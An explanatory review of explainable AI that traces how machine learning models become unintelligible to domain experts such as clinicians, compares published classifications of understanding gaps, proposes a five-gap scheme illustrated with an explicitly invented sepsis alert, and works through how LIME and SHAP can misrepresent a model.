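# Where machine learning models are unintelligible to domain experts, and which explanation pipelines address each failure

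## What does it mean for a model to be unintelligible to an expert?

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples instead of relying on rules written by hand. Hospitals, tax offices and chemistry laboratories use such models for decision support, in which a person makes the decision with the model's output as advice. That person is usually a domain expert, such as a clinician, tax officer or chemist, who is skilled in the field of the decision but not in machine learning. Many of the most accurate models contain millions of fitted numbers and produce recommendations without any reason an expert could check. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to supply those reasons. Its central difficulty is older than the neural networks it now mostly studies, and one of the clearest early cases comes from chess.

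In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a chess program to a computing congress in Toronto. It played only the ending of king and queen against king and rook, and it looked up each move in a table. Thompson had used the machine to work out the best move in every legal position, about 4 million excluding symmetrical duplicates. The side with the queen can win from nearly every position, and masters normally do win against human opponents. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, quotes at length an account that the AI researcher Donald Michie wrote that October. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the table and repeatedly failed to win. The defence looked bizarre to them; for instance, it would separate the king from the rook. When they asked what the key ideas were, the answer was always "It's in the table,"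 according to a later retelling by Michie that *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) reproduces.

Anyone could have printed the table and looked up the right move, so in Michie's terms it was executable by a human. It was not intelligible to one, because each entry pairs a position with a move and doesn't include why the move works. A program at the opposite extreme holds only the rules of chess and searches every line of play to the end of the game. A person can easily check the rules but cannot carry out the search. Between the two, van Emden and Vellino describe programs that divide the ending into subgames, each with a goal that a player would recognise. Michie called the region where a program is both intelligible and executable the "human window". Chess players partly caught up with the table through their own study. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter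 Browne failed to win within the fifty moves the rules allow, from a position that needed 31. He then studied the ending, and later that month he won from another position on the fiftieth move.

Michie was concerned with factories, air traffic control and nuclear power, where mistakes can harm people in a way that losing a chess endgame cannot. He cited the steel company Hoogovens, which in the 1970s put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators as supervisors. The operators could not understand the line's behaviour and were tempted to intervene when the automatic control was working well. After learning to hold back, they failed to intervene when they needed to. Michie concluded that a machine's decisions must be "not only scrutable but refutable". In this sense, the recipient of an explanation refutes it by judging it incorrect or incomplete and giving a reason.

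### Sender, message and recipient

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of intelligibility from Michie. Intelligibility is a relation between a sender, a message and a recipient, and it holds when the recipient can understand and use what the sender conveys. Asking whether a model is intelligible therefore requires specifying the message and the recipient. The model's internals can take any form, provided that the message suits the recipient.

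A model can be intelligible to its builder but not to the expert who uses it. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) gives the example of a hypothetical system that advises on antibiotics for upper respiratory infections. The system multiplies each symptom, such as fever, cough or swollen tonsils, by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the infection is bacterial, here 5 to 10 per cent. The list of weights is a full account for the builder, who can redo the sum and find a bug. The prescribing physician needs to know that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, might cause side effects and would add to antibiotic resistance. Conversely, a developer who reads the weights with ease may have no idea what a given accuracy target means for patients. Broniatowski reserves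 "explanation" for the builder's account and "interpretation" for the physician's, but usage in the field is looser, and "explanation" commonly covers both.

Studies suggest that how people respond to an explanation depends on their background. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested 96 people on explanations that used similar examples to explain an image classifier's output. Response times and ratings of the system's correctness and helpfulness differed sharply between familiar handwritten digits and digits in the Kannada script. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that participants with a technical background read the stated content of explanations more accurately, and *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports marked differences in confidence and understanding between people with and without technical knowledge of computing. *Can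 AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding a written explanation to XAI charts helped participants who seldom used such tools the most, although it measured how well people felt they understood. None of these studies examined doctors on a ward.

The recipient of information can also be a machine. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an older toxicology study in which two learning programs were given the same chemical knowledge in the same notation. One addition to that knowledge made the first program more accurate and the second less accurate. The next addition improved only the second program.

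Intelligibility is separate from accuracy. Thompson's table played perfectly but conveyed nothing. Srinvasan and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing Covid-19 from chest X-rays whose explanation a senior radiologist understood but thought was wrong. Neural networks estimated the probability of findings that radiologists know by name, such as "ground-glass opacity", and a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) combined them into a verdict. The explanation described the path through the tree in words, saying that the patient did not have Covid because the probability of air-space opacification was low, that of an enlarged heart was high, and so on. The radiologist replied that this left out an opacification in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid.

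One radiologist reviewed the model's explanations for 30 test images, refuting 13 and accepting 17. He judged five of the predictions wrong and was unsure about four, although the model's claimed accuracy was above 99 per cent. In four cases he agreed with the prediction but refuted the explanation. A second radiologist refuted a different set of explanations.

In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) had two chemists each hold 20 sessions with a language model to discuss plans for making drug molecules. The chemist with less chemical training and more computing skill agreed with the model at every turn in 12 sessions, and the more expert chemist did so in seven. The 13 refutations are better evidence of intelligibility than the 17 acceptances, since a person can agree with something without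 having followed it. A comparison of two people proves very little, but it would be a mistake to read the less expert chemist's more frequent agreement as better understanding.

Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. The Covid text was faithful to the decision tree, because the system took it directly from the path through the tree. But it didn't explain why a neural network had rated the opacification as unlikely, and the mistake probably arose in that rating. An explanation can also be fluent, easy to follow and false about the model, and an expert who sees only the explanation has no direct way to tell.

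### An invented sepsis alert

The example below illustrates the steps between data and decision. Its alert, ward, patient and numbers are all invented.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. An emergency ward uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis from heart rate, breathing rate, systolic blood pressure, temperature and blood lactate, which often builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. One patient has a heart rate of 118 beats a minute, a breathing rate of 24 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 96, a temperature of 37.0 °C and a lactate of 3.1. The model estimates her risk at 0.34, and the alarm sounds because this is above the ward's threshold of 0.30.

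The chain begins with raw data: monitor traces, a laboratory result and a temperature that a nurse typed in. Some of it is late or missing. Data scientists then turn the raw data into features, the numbers that the model takes as input. "Heart rate" might be the highest reading of the past hour. "Lactate" might be the latest result, however old, and a doctor who sees 3.1 on the screen may not know that the blood sample is five hours old. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for recording how explanations come about, treats this preparation as a separate step and the meaning of the inputs as something an observer may or may not understand.

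To train the model, the data scientists choose a family of formulas, and a fitting procedure searches for the numbers that best match past patients' records to their outcomes. The formula then stays fixed and turns any five inputs into a risk. If the formula is complicated, neither the doctor nor the data scientist can see from a risk of 0.34 what produced it. An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure that produces an account of the model's output or behaviour.

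### The main kinds of explanation method

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. The method SHAP runs the model on many combinations of inputs, fills in the left-out ones with values from a background group of patients, and averages the difference that each input makes. For the invented patient, it might start from the group's average risk of 0.06, add 0.12 for lactate, 0.08 for blood pressure, 0.05 for heart rate and 0.04 for breathing rate, and subtract 0.01 for temperature, giving 0.34. LIME, another widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's values, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that matches the model near the patient's values. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation.

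For images, the usual form of attribution is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the output. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known case in which a classifier labelled a photograph of a husky as a wolf, and LIME marked the snow in the photograph as the relevant region.

A surrogate is a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first. It may cover all patients, like a short decision tree that usually agrees with the sepsis model, or only cases similar to one patient's, like LIME's weighted sum. Experts read the surrogate instead of the original, so what they learn about the original depends on how closely the surrogate matches it.

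Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, if the lactate had been 2.2 and everything else the same, the risk would have been 0.27 and the alarm would have stayed off. But it may not be possible to make that change in practice, and Zhong points out that a method may fully document its search for a counterfactual without offering evidence that the change is feasible.

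Concept-based explanations are expressed in concepts, the categories that people in a field can name and already use. A sepsis model might output "poor circulation" instead of separate numbers for lactate and blood pressure. Some builders design the model to predict the named concepts first and base its final prediction on them, much as the Covid system did. Others search a finished model for internal patterns that correspond to concepts.

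The remaining option is to replace the separate explainer with a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules. Another example is the GA2M, which adds up one curve for each input and a small heat map for each selected pair of inputs. Broniatowski shows one that estimates the risk that a pneumonia patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Experts read such a model itself, so there is no explainer to misdescribe it. But Thompson's table could also be read directly, so intelligibility still depends on who is reading.

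### From the display to the decision, and back

Doctors rarely see an explainer's raw output. Somebody first decides which contributions to drop and whether to show the rest as a bar chart, a sentence or a red triangle. Zhong treats this selection and wording as a separate step that must not add claims the earlier steps gave no evidence for.

Broniatowski draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account in which people take in a precise version of what they see and, in parallel, a rough gist of what it means to them. In this account, people prefer to decide using the roughest version that still makes a useful distinction. The doctor reading the display probably reasons with something like "this could be sepsis, and waiting is dangerous" rather than with 0.34, and then either orders antibiotics or doesn't.

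In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) describe explanation as a sequence in which a method provides information, the information helps someone understand, and that understanding helps them meet a goal. Context affects the last two steps, so an explanation that works in a quiet office may fail in a crowded ward. They distinguish users such as doctors from developers, regulators, the organisations that deploy a system and the people its outputs affect, each with their own goals. They also reviewed more than 100 publications that claimed benefits from explanation and found that only a few had tested those benefits.

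Information can also travel from the expert to the model. Suppose the invented patient had a seizure twenty minutes before the blood test. The doctor knows that seizures raise lactate, and the chart shows lactate as the main reason for the alarm. She has a good argument against the alarm, but the model can use it only in a suitable form, perhaps as a sixth input for recent seizures or a correction to the training records. The explanation pipeline consists of the steps and people through which information passes in either direction. Researchers have published several classifications of where it fails, but the path from expert to model long received less attention. Even Michie's later division of learning systems into three classes concerned only what a machine could convey to people.

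Srinvasan and colleagues use a puzzle to illustrate how much a machine can gain when experts send information back to it. The machine must learn to separate two kinds of points scattered over a blank page, and it does no better than guessing. A geographer then supplies the underlying map, which shows that all the points of one kind are port cities, and accuracy rises to 100 per cent. The example is constructed, and real expert knowledge seldom fits so neatly. They complain that most explainable AI stops after a single message from machine to human, and compare it to a car that displays its speed in furlongs per fortnight and does nothing when the driver brakes. With such a system on the invented ward, the doctor would dismiss the alarm, and it would sound again for the next patient who came in after a seizure.

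## At which points can understanding fail, and how have the failures been classified?

One line of classifications began in marketing. By the early 2000s, statistical models could help managers set prices or choose which customers should get a catalogue, but most managers ignored them. In *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006) cite an estimate that only 5 to 6 per cent of retailers used price-optimisation models. They suspected that managers rated good systems poorly partly because the managers' understanding of customers differed from the systems' models, and the systems did little to reconcile the two.

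### Gaps between people, models and reality

Kayande and colleagues compare three models of the same situation. The mental model is a manager's sense of how much each factor matters. The system's model is the formula in the software. The true model is the process that produces the outcomes, which people observe only in part. Suppose a company chooses customers for a mailing by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. The manager might give the most weight to spending and the formula to recency, while customers' actual behavior matches neither exactly. Any two of these models can differ, so there are three gaps: between user and system, between system and reality, and between user and reality.

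Most work in marketing science tried to bring systems closer to reality, but Kayande and colleagues concentrated on the gap between user and system. A manager whose instinct conflicts with the software's advice feels uncertain and rates the software lower, even if following the advice would improve results. If the software is close to reality, a manager who absorbs its reasoning gets closer to reality too. In their experiment, users did a direct-marketing task with software that could show them how much better they might do, how to correct their weights, or both. The version published in 2009, *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, reports that the two kinds of feedback together brought users' thinking into line with the system and improved their opinion of it. Either kind alone had little effect on their thinking. The proposed reason is that seeing how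 much they could improve makes people try harder without showing them what to change, while a correction lets them copy the answer without working out why it is right.

The argument assumes that the system is better than its user. That was true in the experiment by design, but on a hospital ward a doctor could learn the model's mistakes from the same feedback. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), object that even a model that usually beats its users will be wrong in many cases where a user is right. They worked on software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. Their explanations list a minimal set of words whose removal would change the page's classification. For one page labelled as adult content, the list had six words, including "welcome". The word seems odd, but it is relevant because adult sites often open by welcoming visitors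 and asking them to confirm their age. An explanation can close the gap between user and model by improving either one. Here the reader learned something about web pages, but another odd word might have revealed a fault in the model, which the developers could then repair.

Martens and Provost also replaced the single user with three roles: a customer who wants to know why the software blocked her advertisement on a particular page, a manager who has to approve the model and answer complaints about it, and a developer who has to find its bugs. Each role has one gap with the model and another with reality, and the gap between the model and reality makes seven. They mention that the roles can also misunderstand each other but don't count those gaps. They warn that a model adjusted to agree with its users moves away from reality wherever the users are wrong.

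*Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) added misunderstanding between people to the classification. Drawing on case studies of AI projects in a tax office, an emergency ward and a large company, it identifies six gaps, one between each pair of four elements: data scientists, domain experts, the AI model and "domain reality". Since each of the three schemes numbers its gaps differently, they are easiest to compare by which two elements each gap separates.

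| Gap between | Kayande and colleagues | Martens and Provost | Rinta-Kahila and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person and the model | User and system | Customer, manager and developer, each with the model | Domain expert and model; data scientist and model |
| A person and reality | User and reality | Customer, manager and developer, each with reality | Domain expert and reality; data scientist and reality |
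| The model and reality | System and reality | Model and reality | Model and reality |
| Two groups of people | None | Mentioned but not counted | Data scientist and domain expert |

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe several points at which understanding can fail. Domain experts lack the technical skill to interpret the model, and if it is opaque, data scientists may not fully understand it either. Data scientists also lack the deep knowledge of the field needed to build a relevant model. The experts' own view of the field may be biased or incomplete, and the model may represent the field badly. Finally, experts and data scientists think about the problem differently. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues concede that "domain reality" is hard to establish, because the labels a project treats as the truth can be wrong, and experts may revise them.

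The six-gap model shows clearly who needs to talk to whom, but it is much less precise about the gap between the domain expert and the model. Suppose the doctor in the invented sepsis example has misunderstood why the alarm went off. The chart on her screen may misdescribe the model, it may be correct but use terms that mean nothing to her, or the model may rely on a pattern for which medicine has no concept. The six-gap model would classify all three as a gap between expert and model, and attribute it to the expert's lack of technical skill. Technical training might help her read the chart, but it wouldn't fix a chart that misdescribes the model.

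The lines also have no direction, so they show the same gap for a doctor who cannot follow the model and a doctor whose objection never reaches it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues recorded which side moved when a gap narrowed in their cases, but they set aside explanations that people give to machines, such as a user telling a chatbot what information she needs.

### Where the explanation method comes in

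Unlike these gap models, *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) treats the explanation method as a separate component, one of three that have to work. The model must predict accurately, the explainer must give a faithful account that addresses the user's needs, and the user must understand and use that account properly. The paper derives two families of failure from a review of recent research.

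Failures of the system include misleading explanations, in which the prediction is wrong or the explainer is unfaithful to the model, and contradictions, such as two explanation methods disagreeing about the same output. Failures on the user's side can occur even when the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful. In a mismatch, the explanation has the wrong form for the user, such as a list of contributions when a doctor wanted alternative diagnoses. A counterintuitive explanation conflicts with what an expert already knows. In a biased inference, the user draws a wrong conclusion because of a general habit of thought, such as giving too much weight to whatever came first.

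The typology includes the false chart that the six-gap model misses. However, its distinction between system and user is hard to maintain, as Bove and colleagues partly acknowledge. For example, two patients may seem nearly identical to a doctor but get very different charts. The explainer's random sampling may have come out differently the second time. The model's output may change abruptly between the two patients, in which case the charts should differ. Or the doctor and the model may use different criteria for similarity. Some researchers have proposed training a new model whose behaviour suits the explainer better. Bove and colleagues call this paradoxical, since the explainer was meant to describe the model.

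Bove and colleagues' handling of faithfulness is also open to question. They count explanation methods that apply a fixed formula as faithful by design, because these methods deliver exactly what their formulas define. But a formula can be computed perfectly and still describe the model poorly. If a doctor were misled by such an explanation, their definition would count this as a failure on the user's side. It makes more sense to judge faithfulness by how well the explanation describes the model.

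"Counterintuitive" is an awkward category too. When an expert finds an explanation strange, she may be mistaken, the model may be wrong, or it may have picked up something real that her field hasn't noticed. Bove and colleagues accept that a surprising explanation isn't always a failure and can lead to a repair or a discovery. The category therefore identifies the expert's reaction but not its cause. The typology also covers only communication from model to user. It includes remedies that build expert knowledge into explanations or models, but it has no category for an expert's objection that fails to reach the model.

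*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter list, of three gaps, as part of a broader critique of explainable AI. The paper argues that qualified experts should test a system's outputs and certify its performance, instead of relying on explanations added after training. The knowledge gap is between AI scientists' technical expertise and the frameworks that domain experts use. For example, a radiologist who has found a breast lesion and is deciding whether to order a biopsy gains nothing from a saliency map that highlights the same lesion. The interpretation gap is between the explanation and the model's internal process. Highlighted pixels may look like diseased tissue to a radiologist when the model was responding to an imaging artefact that the explanation method cannot show. The validation gap is between the correlations a model has found and the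 causes an expert needs to know. A model might link patients' social and economic status to how well a treatment works, but a doctor choosing a physical treatment needs to know about the disease.

Despite its name, the interpretation gap mostly concerns explainers that misrepresent models, and it matches Bove and colleagues' category of unfaithful explanations. The knowledge gap combines two problems that can occur separately. Data scientists may talk to radiologists regularly and know what they need, yet have only a method that produces saliency maps. Conversely, an explanation may use appropriate medical terms even though its builders misunderstand how the ward works.

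The validation gap should also be divided into two kinds of failure. In the first, the model relies on correlations that don't hold outside the training data, so it makes mistakes. In the second, the model works well but people misread its explanation. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model that uses applicants' age only to correct other variables for the effects of age. In this example, age has no direct relationship with default, but an attribution method may correctly show that the model depends on it. A loan officer who concludes that age affects default has mistaken a fact about the model for a fact about borrowers.

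### Following a single claim

Zhong records how each claim in an explanation was produced, instead of starting from a list of failures. The framework sorts the work behind an explanation into five roles: establishing what the data mean, reading the model's mechanism, recording its outputs, running any additional analysis, and selecting and wording the result for an audience. Each claim carries a record of its source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it depends on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. If necessary evidence is missing, the analyst marks it as unresolved.

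For the statement that lactate added 0.12 to the invented patient's risk, the source is the model's output for many combinations of inputs, and the operation is SHAP. The statement assumes a particular background group of patients, and its limitation is that it describes the model's score, not her illness. If the display shows "high lactate is the main reason for this alarm", the record should link that message to the SHAP calculation. The record should also explain what "lactate" means here. To fill in that entry, an analyst would have to find out that the value can be five hours old.

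This approach can distinguish failures that broader categories group together. Zhong describes attributions that are mathematically sound but apply to features the model constructed, so a user cannot tell what the numbers refer to. A readable list of rules can fail differently, by showing why a patient counts as high-risk but not why she counts as high-risk rather than medium-risk, which the doctor may need to know.

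The evidence for the framework is thin. Zhong alone applied it to three methods chosen for their variety, with no second person to check the coding and no user study. A complete record also doesn't make an explanation faithful or understandable. Recipients can give feedback, but it changes only the question and the context before the explanation procedure runs again. The doctor could report the seizure and receive a better account of the alarm, but the model would not change.

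### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers and social scientists usually start from opacity, meaning what people cannot see in a system and why. Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016) distinguishes three forms. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to read it, or the nature and scale of machine learning may make it hard to follow even for someone with full access and the right training. The distinction matters in practice because publishing the code would end the secrecy but would not help a nurse who cannot read it. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to eight sources of opacity in three groups (architectural, analytical and socio-technical) and suggests remedies for each source.

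Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (2022), argue that earlier schemes are still based too much on the system's inner workings and too little on what people want from it. Their example is a molecular biologist who wants to know how genetic mutations lead to a disease. Computer scientists usually call a decision tree transparent and a deep neural network opaque, but the two may be equally opaque to this biologist, since neither describes the mechanism by which the mutations cause the disease. Researchers who study human vision can even find a neural network more transparent than a set of rules, because it suggests how a brain-like system could perform the same task.

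One classification divides opacity into three kinds. Access opacity means that people cannot inspect the parts of the system they need to see, whether in the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. What they need depends on their purpose: a biologist may be satisfied with a general description of what the system does, while an engineer checking its reliability may want the algorithm, the code and even details of the hardware. Link opacity arises in science when a model predicts a phenomenon well but reveals too little about its causes, mechanism or underlying laws. Semantic opacity concerns the meaning of what the system has learned.

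Engineers can state exactly how training adjusts a network and still be unable to name the distinctions that the trained network draws. Boge calls this gap between scientific success and human understanding the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him. Researchers often worry that a network's success rests on a similar trick, but Boge worries that the network may have learned something real and important that people have no concept for. He quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said that AlphaFold had improved predictions of protein structure without directly improving people's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

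The gap models don't account for this. They can record that an expert doesn't understand a model, but their remedy is a better explanation, which still needs concepts to express it. The taxonomies of opacity, by contrast, describe what a person cannot see or grasp, but mostly leave out the explainer between the person and the model. They also contain little about whether the person's own knowledge can reach the system.

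### Why a wrong model is a different problem

Some of the classified failures are failures of accuracy rather than intelligibility. They include the gap between model and reality in each of the gap models, the wrong predictions that Bove and colleagues count among explanation failures, and the part of the validation gap that concerns models relying on the wrong things. When a model badly estimates the risk to a patient with an infection, for example, the estimate is wrong, but no message has been misunderstood.

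Thompson's chess table was accurate but unintelligible, whereas a rule that flags every patient over 60 for sepsis would be intelligible to anyone but a terrible test. Improving that rule would require better medicine, not the kind of explanation the table needs.

Explanations matter to accuracy because they can expose mistakes. If the chart shows that a seizure patient's alarm depends on her lactate, the doctor has a reason to doubt the alarm that the number 0.34 alone could not provide. Biases can go unnoticed in an opaque model, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out. This is the best argument for putting accuracy in the same scheme as understanding. But repairing an inaccurate model takes several exchanges, and any of them can fail. The explainer has to describe the model correctly, the doctor has to see what is wrong, and the doctor's objection has to reach someone or something that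 can change the model. If all these failures were classified under a single gap called "model and reality", readers could not tell which exchange had failed.

The same goes for an expert who is wrong about her own field. Her mistake is a gap between her beliefs and reality. It limits how much weight her refutations deserve, but it doesn't show that she misunderstood the model.

### Five gaps

The five-part classification below combines these published frameworks, none of which contains all five parts. It follows information from one party to the next along the explanation pipeline, and treats two failures as separate when fixing one would not fix the other.

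The model-to-explainer gap occurs when the explanation method misrepresents the model. This category draws on what Bove and colleagues call unfaithful explanations and what Afroogh and colleagues call the interpretation gap. The vocabulary gap occurs when the explanation is faithful but doesn't use the expert's terms or doesn't answer the expert's question. It includes what Bove and colleagues call mismatches, the loan officer's misreading, and the unreadable features that Zhong describes.

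The missing-concept gap occurs when the model relies on a distinction for which experts have no concept. It includes semantic opacity and Boge's problem. It needs a different repair from the vocabulary gap, though it could be classed as an extreme case of one. If "feature 212" measures poor circulation, a translator can replace the label with "poor circulation". If it measures something medicine has never distinguished, there is nothing to translate it into, and people would first have to learn a new concept.

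The expert-to-model gap occurs when the expert's knowledge or objections do not reach the model in a form it can use. Martens and Provost come closest to describing this gap when they point out that users can help correct a model. The builder-to-expert gap, taken from Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, occurs when the data scientists who build a system and the experts who use it do not understand each other.

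| Gap | Sender | Recipient | What fails | How it would look in the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-to-explainer | Model | Explanation method | The account does not describe what the model computed | The chart shows a normal temperature lowering the risk slightly. In the model, a normal temperature combined with fast breathing raised it. |
| Vocabulary | Explanation method | Domain expert | The account is faithful, but its terms or its question are not the expert's | The chart reads "lactate +0.12". The doctor wants to know whether infection or something else explains the lactate. |
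| Missing-concept | Model, through a faithful explanation | Domain expert | The expert's field has no concept for what the model detects | A later version reads the full heart trace and reacts to a pattern that often precedes sepsis. The display can highlight the pattern, but no doctor can say what it is. |
| Expert-to-model | Domain expert | Model | The expert's knowledge has no usable way in | The doctor knows about the seizure and dismisses the alarm. The model has no input for seizures and learns nothing from the dismissal. |
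| Builder-to-expert | Data scientists or domain experts | The other group | Each side works from assumptions the other does not know | The data scientists treat the last lactate result as current. The doctors don't know that the threshold of 0.30 was a compromise to limit the number of alarms. |

Some problems in the published schemes fall outside these five. Secrecy is one, because a vendor who refuses to disclose a model is withholding information rather than explaining it badly, and the remedy is a contract or a law. Biased inference is another, at least where the expert understands the explanation but reasons badly from it. It matters for whether explanations improve decisions, which is a separate question from whether anyone understood them.

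The gaps are hard to tell apart in practice because several of them can produce the same complaint. When a doctor looks at the chart and says "that can't be right", the chart may describe the model incorrectly, describe it correctly but with labels that mislead her, correctly show a pattern that is new to medicine, or correctly describe a bad model. Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, partly because developers can do so without involving users. Another reason to check it first is that, until someone does, nobody can tell whether the doctor disagrees with the model or only with the chart's description of it.

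A gap that has closed may also open again. Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, build on an older idea from research on workplace software that there is always a gap between what people need from a system and what the technology can support. People's needs keep changing, and technical systems are rigid by comparison. They therefore recommend mapping the gap to find where narrowing it would help most, rather than expecting to close it. A chart designed with one group of emergency doctors may suit them but confuse the doctors who replace them, even if the model has not changed.

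## Can the explanation method misrepresent the model?

LIME and SHAP both run a model on many sets of input values besides the patient's own and summarize the outputs as one number per feature. The chart the doctor sees can misrepresent the model when this summary is too simple to capture what the model does. It can also mislead her when the extra sets of values don't suit her question, which is hard to tell without the formulas.

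### How LIME fits its local model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The method first rewrites the case in terms a person can read, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible. It then makes altered copies by removing some of these parts at random, runs the model $f$ on each copy $z$, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original case $x$:

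$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, LIME searches for a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of a few terms, that stays close to $f$ on the copies with the most weight:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

$z'$ is the readable version of $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, for instance by capping the number of words in the sum. For a table of measurements, LIME varies the numbers instead of deleting parts of the input.

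The width $\sigma$ can change which features appear to matter. Suppose the risk in the invented sepsis model climbs with lactate up to 3.0 and is flat above that, and the patient's lactate is 3.1. If $\sigma$ is tiny, only copies very close to 3.1 count, so the fitted slope is near zero and lactate appears irrelevant. With a larger $\sigma$, copies at 2.0 and 2.5 also count, and lactate gets a clearly positive weight. Each sum is a fair summary of its own neighbourhood, but the bar chart doesn't show a doctor how large that neighbourhood is.

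Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful weighted sum. The readable terms can also be unable to express the model's reason. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of visible patches can explain why, because the colour is in every patch. They suggest measuring how well $g$ matches $f$ on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

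LIME can still reveal real faults in a model. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

### How Shapley values divide credit

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee treat the inputs as players and the gap between this patient's output and the average output as the winnings. Imagine revealing the patient's values one at a time, in random order, and noting how far the expected output moves at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average movement it causes over all possible orders:

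$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is the set already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. The sepsis model's five inputs have 120 orders and 32 subsets, so a computer can go through them all. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so the general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, samples some of them and estimates the values with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

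Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way to give each input one number while satisfying three properties. The numbers add up to the gap they are meant to explain. An absent input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not go down.

This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an improvised score, but the theorem takes $v$ as given. Most models need a value for every input, so someone must define the sepsis model's output when lactate is unknown. Lundberg and Lee define it by averaging over the values that the missing inputs tend to take given the known ones. Because that is hard to compute, they approximate it by treating the inputs as independent. The two rules can give different explanations for the same model and patient.

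### One case with two answers

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum give an example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). A model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and its output is $x_1$. In the records, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 1 in half of the records and 0 in the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that $x_1$ is 1 if the laboratory has confirmed an infection and $x_2$ is 1 if the patient is on antibiotics.

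The case to explain is (1,1). Its output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two inputs. We first compute $v$ for every set of known inputs.

| Known inputs | $v$ if missing inputs are filled in independently | $v$ if missing inputs are conditioned on the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

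The rules differ only in the third row. Filling in independently means drawing $x_1$ from all the records, where it is 1 half the time, so the expected output is 0.5. Conditioning means drawing $x_1$ only from records with $x_2 = 1$, where it is always 1, so the expected output is 1.

The second step is to reveal $x_1$ and $x_2$ in both possible orders. Under independent filling, revealing $x_1$ first raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and revealing $x_2$ afterwards doesn't change it. Revealing $x_2$ first leaves the output at 0.5, and revealing $x_1$ then raises it to 1. In both orders $x_1$ contributes 0.5 and $x_2$ contributes 0, so the averages are 0.5 and 0.

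Under conditioning, revealing $x_1$ first again gives it a credit of 0.5 and $x_2$ a credit of 0. But revealing $x_2$ first moves the output from 0.5 to 1, so $x_2$ gets 0.5 and $x_1$ gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 0.25.

A clinician who sees 0.5 for the laboratory result and 0 for antibiotics would correctly conclude that the model ignores antibiotics. But it would be a mistake to infer that antibiotics are unrelated to infection, because in these records infection can be predicted perfectly from antibiotic use.

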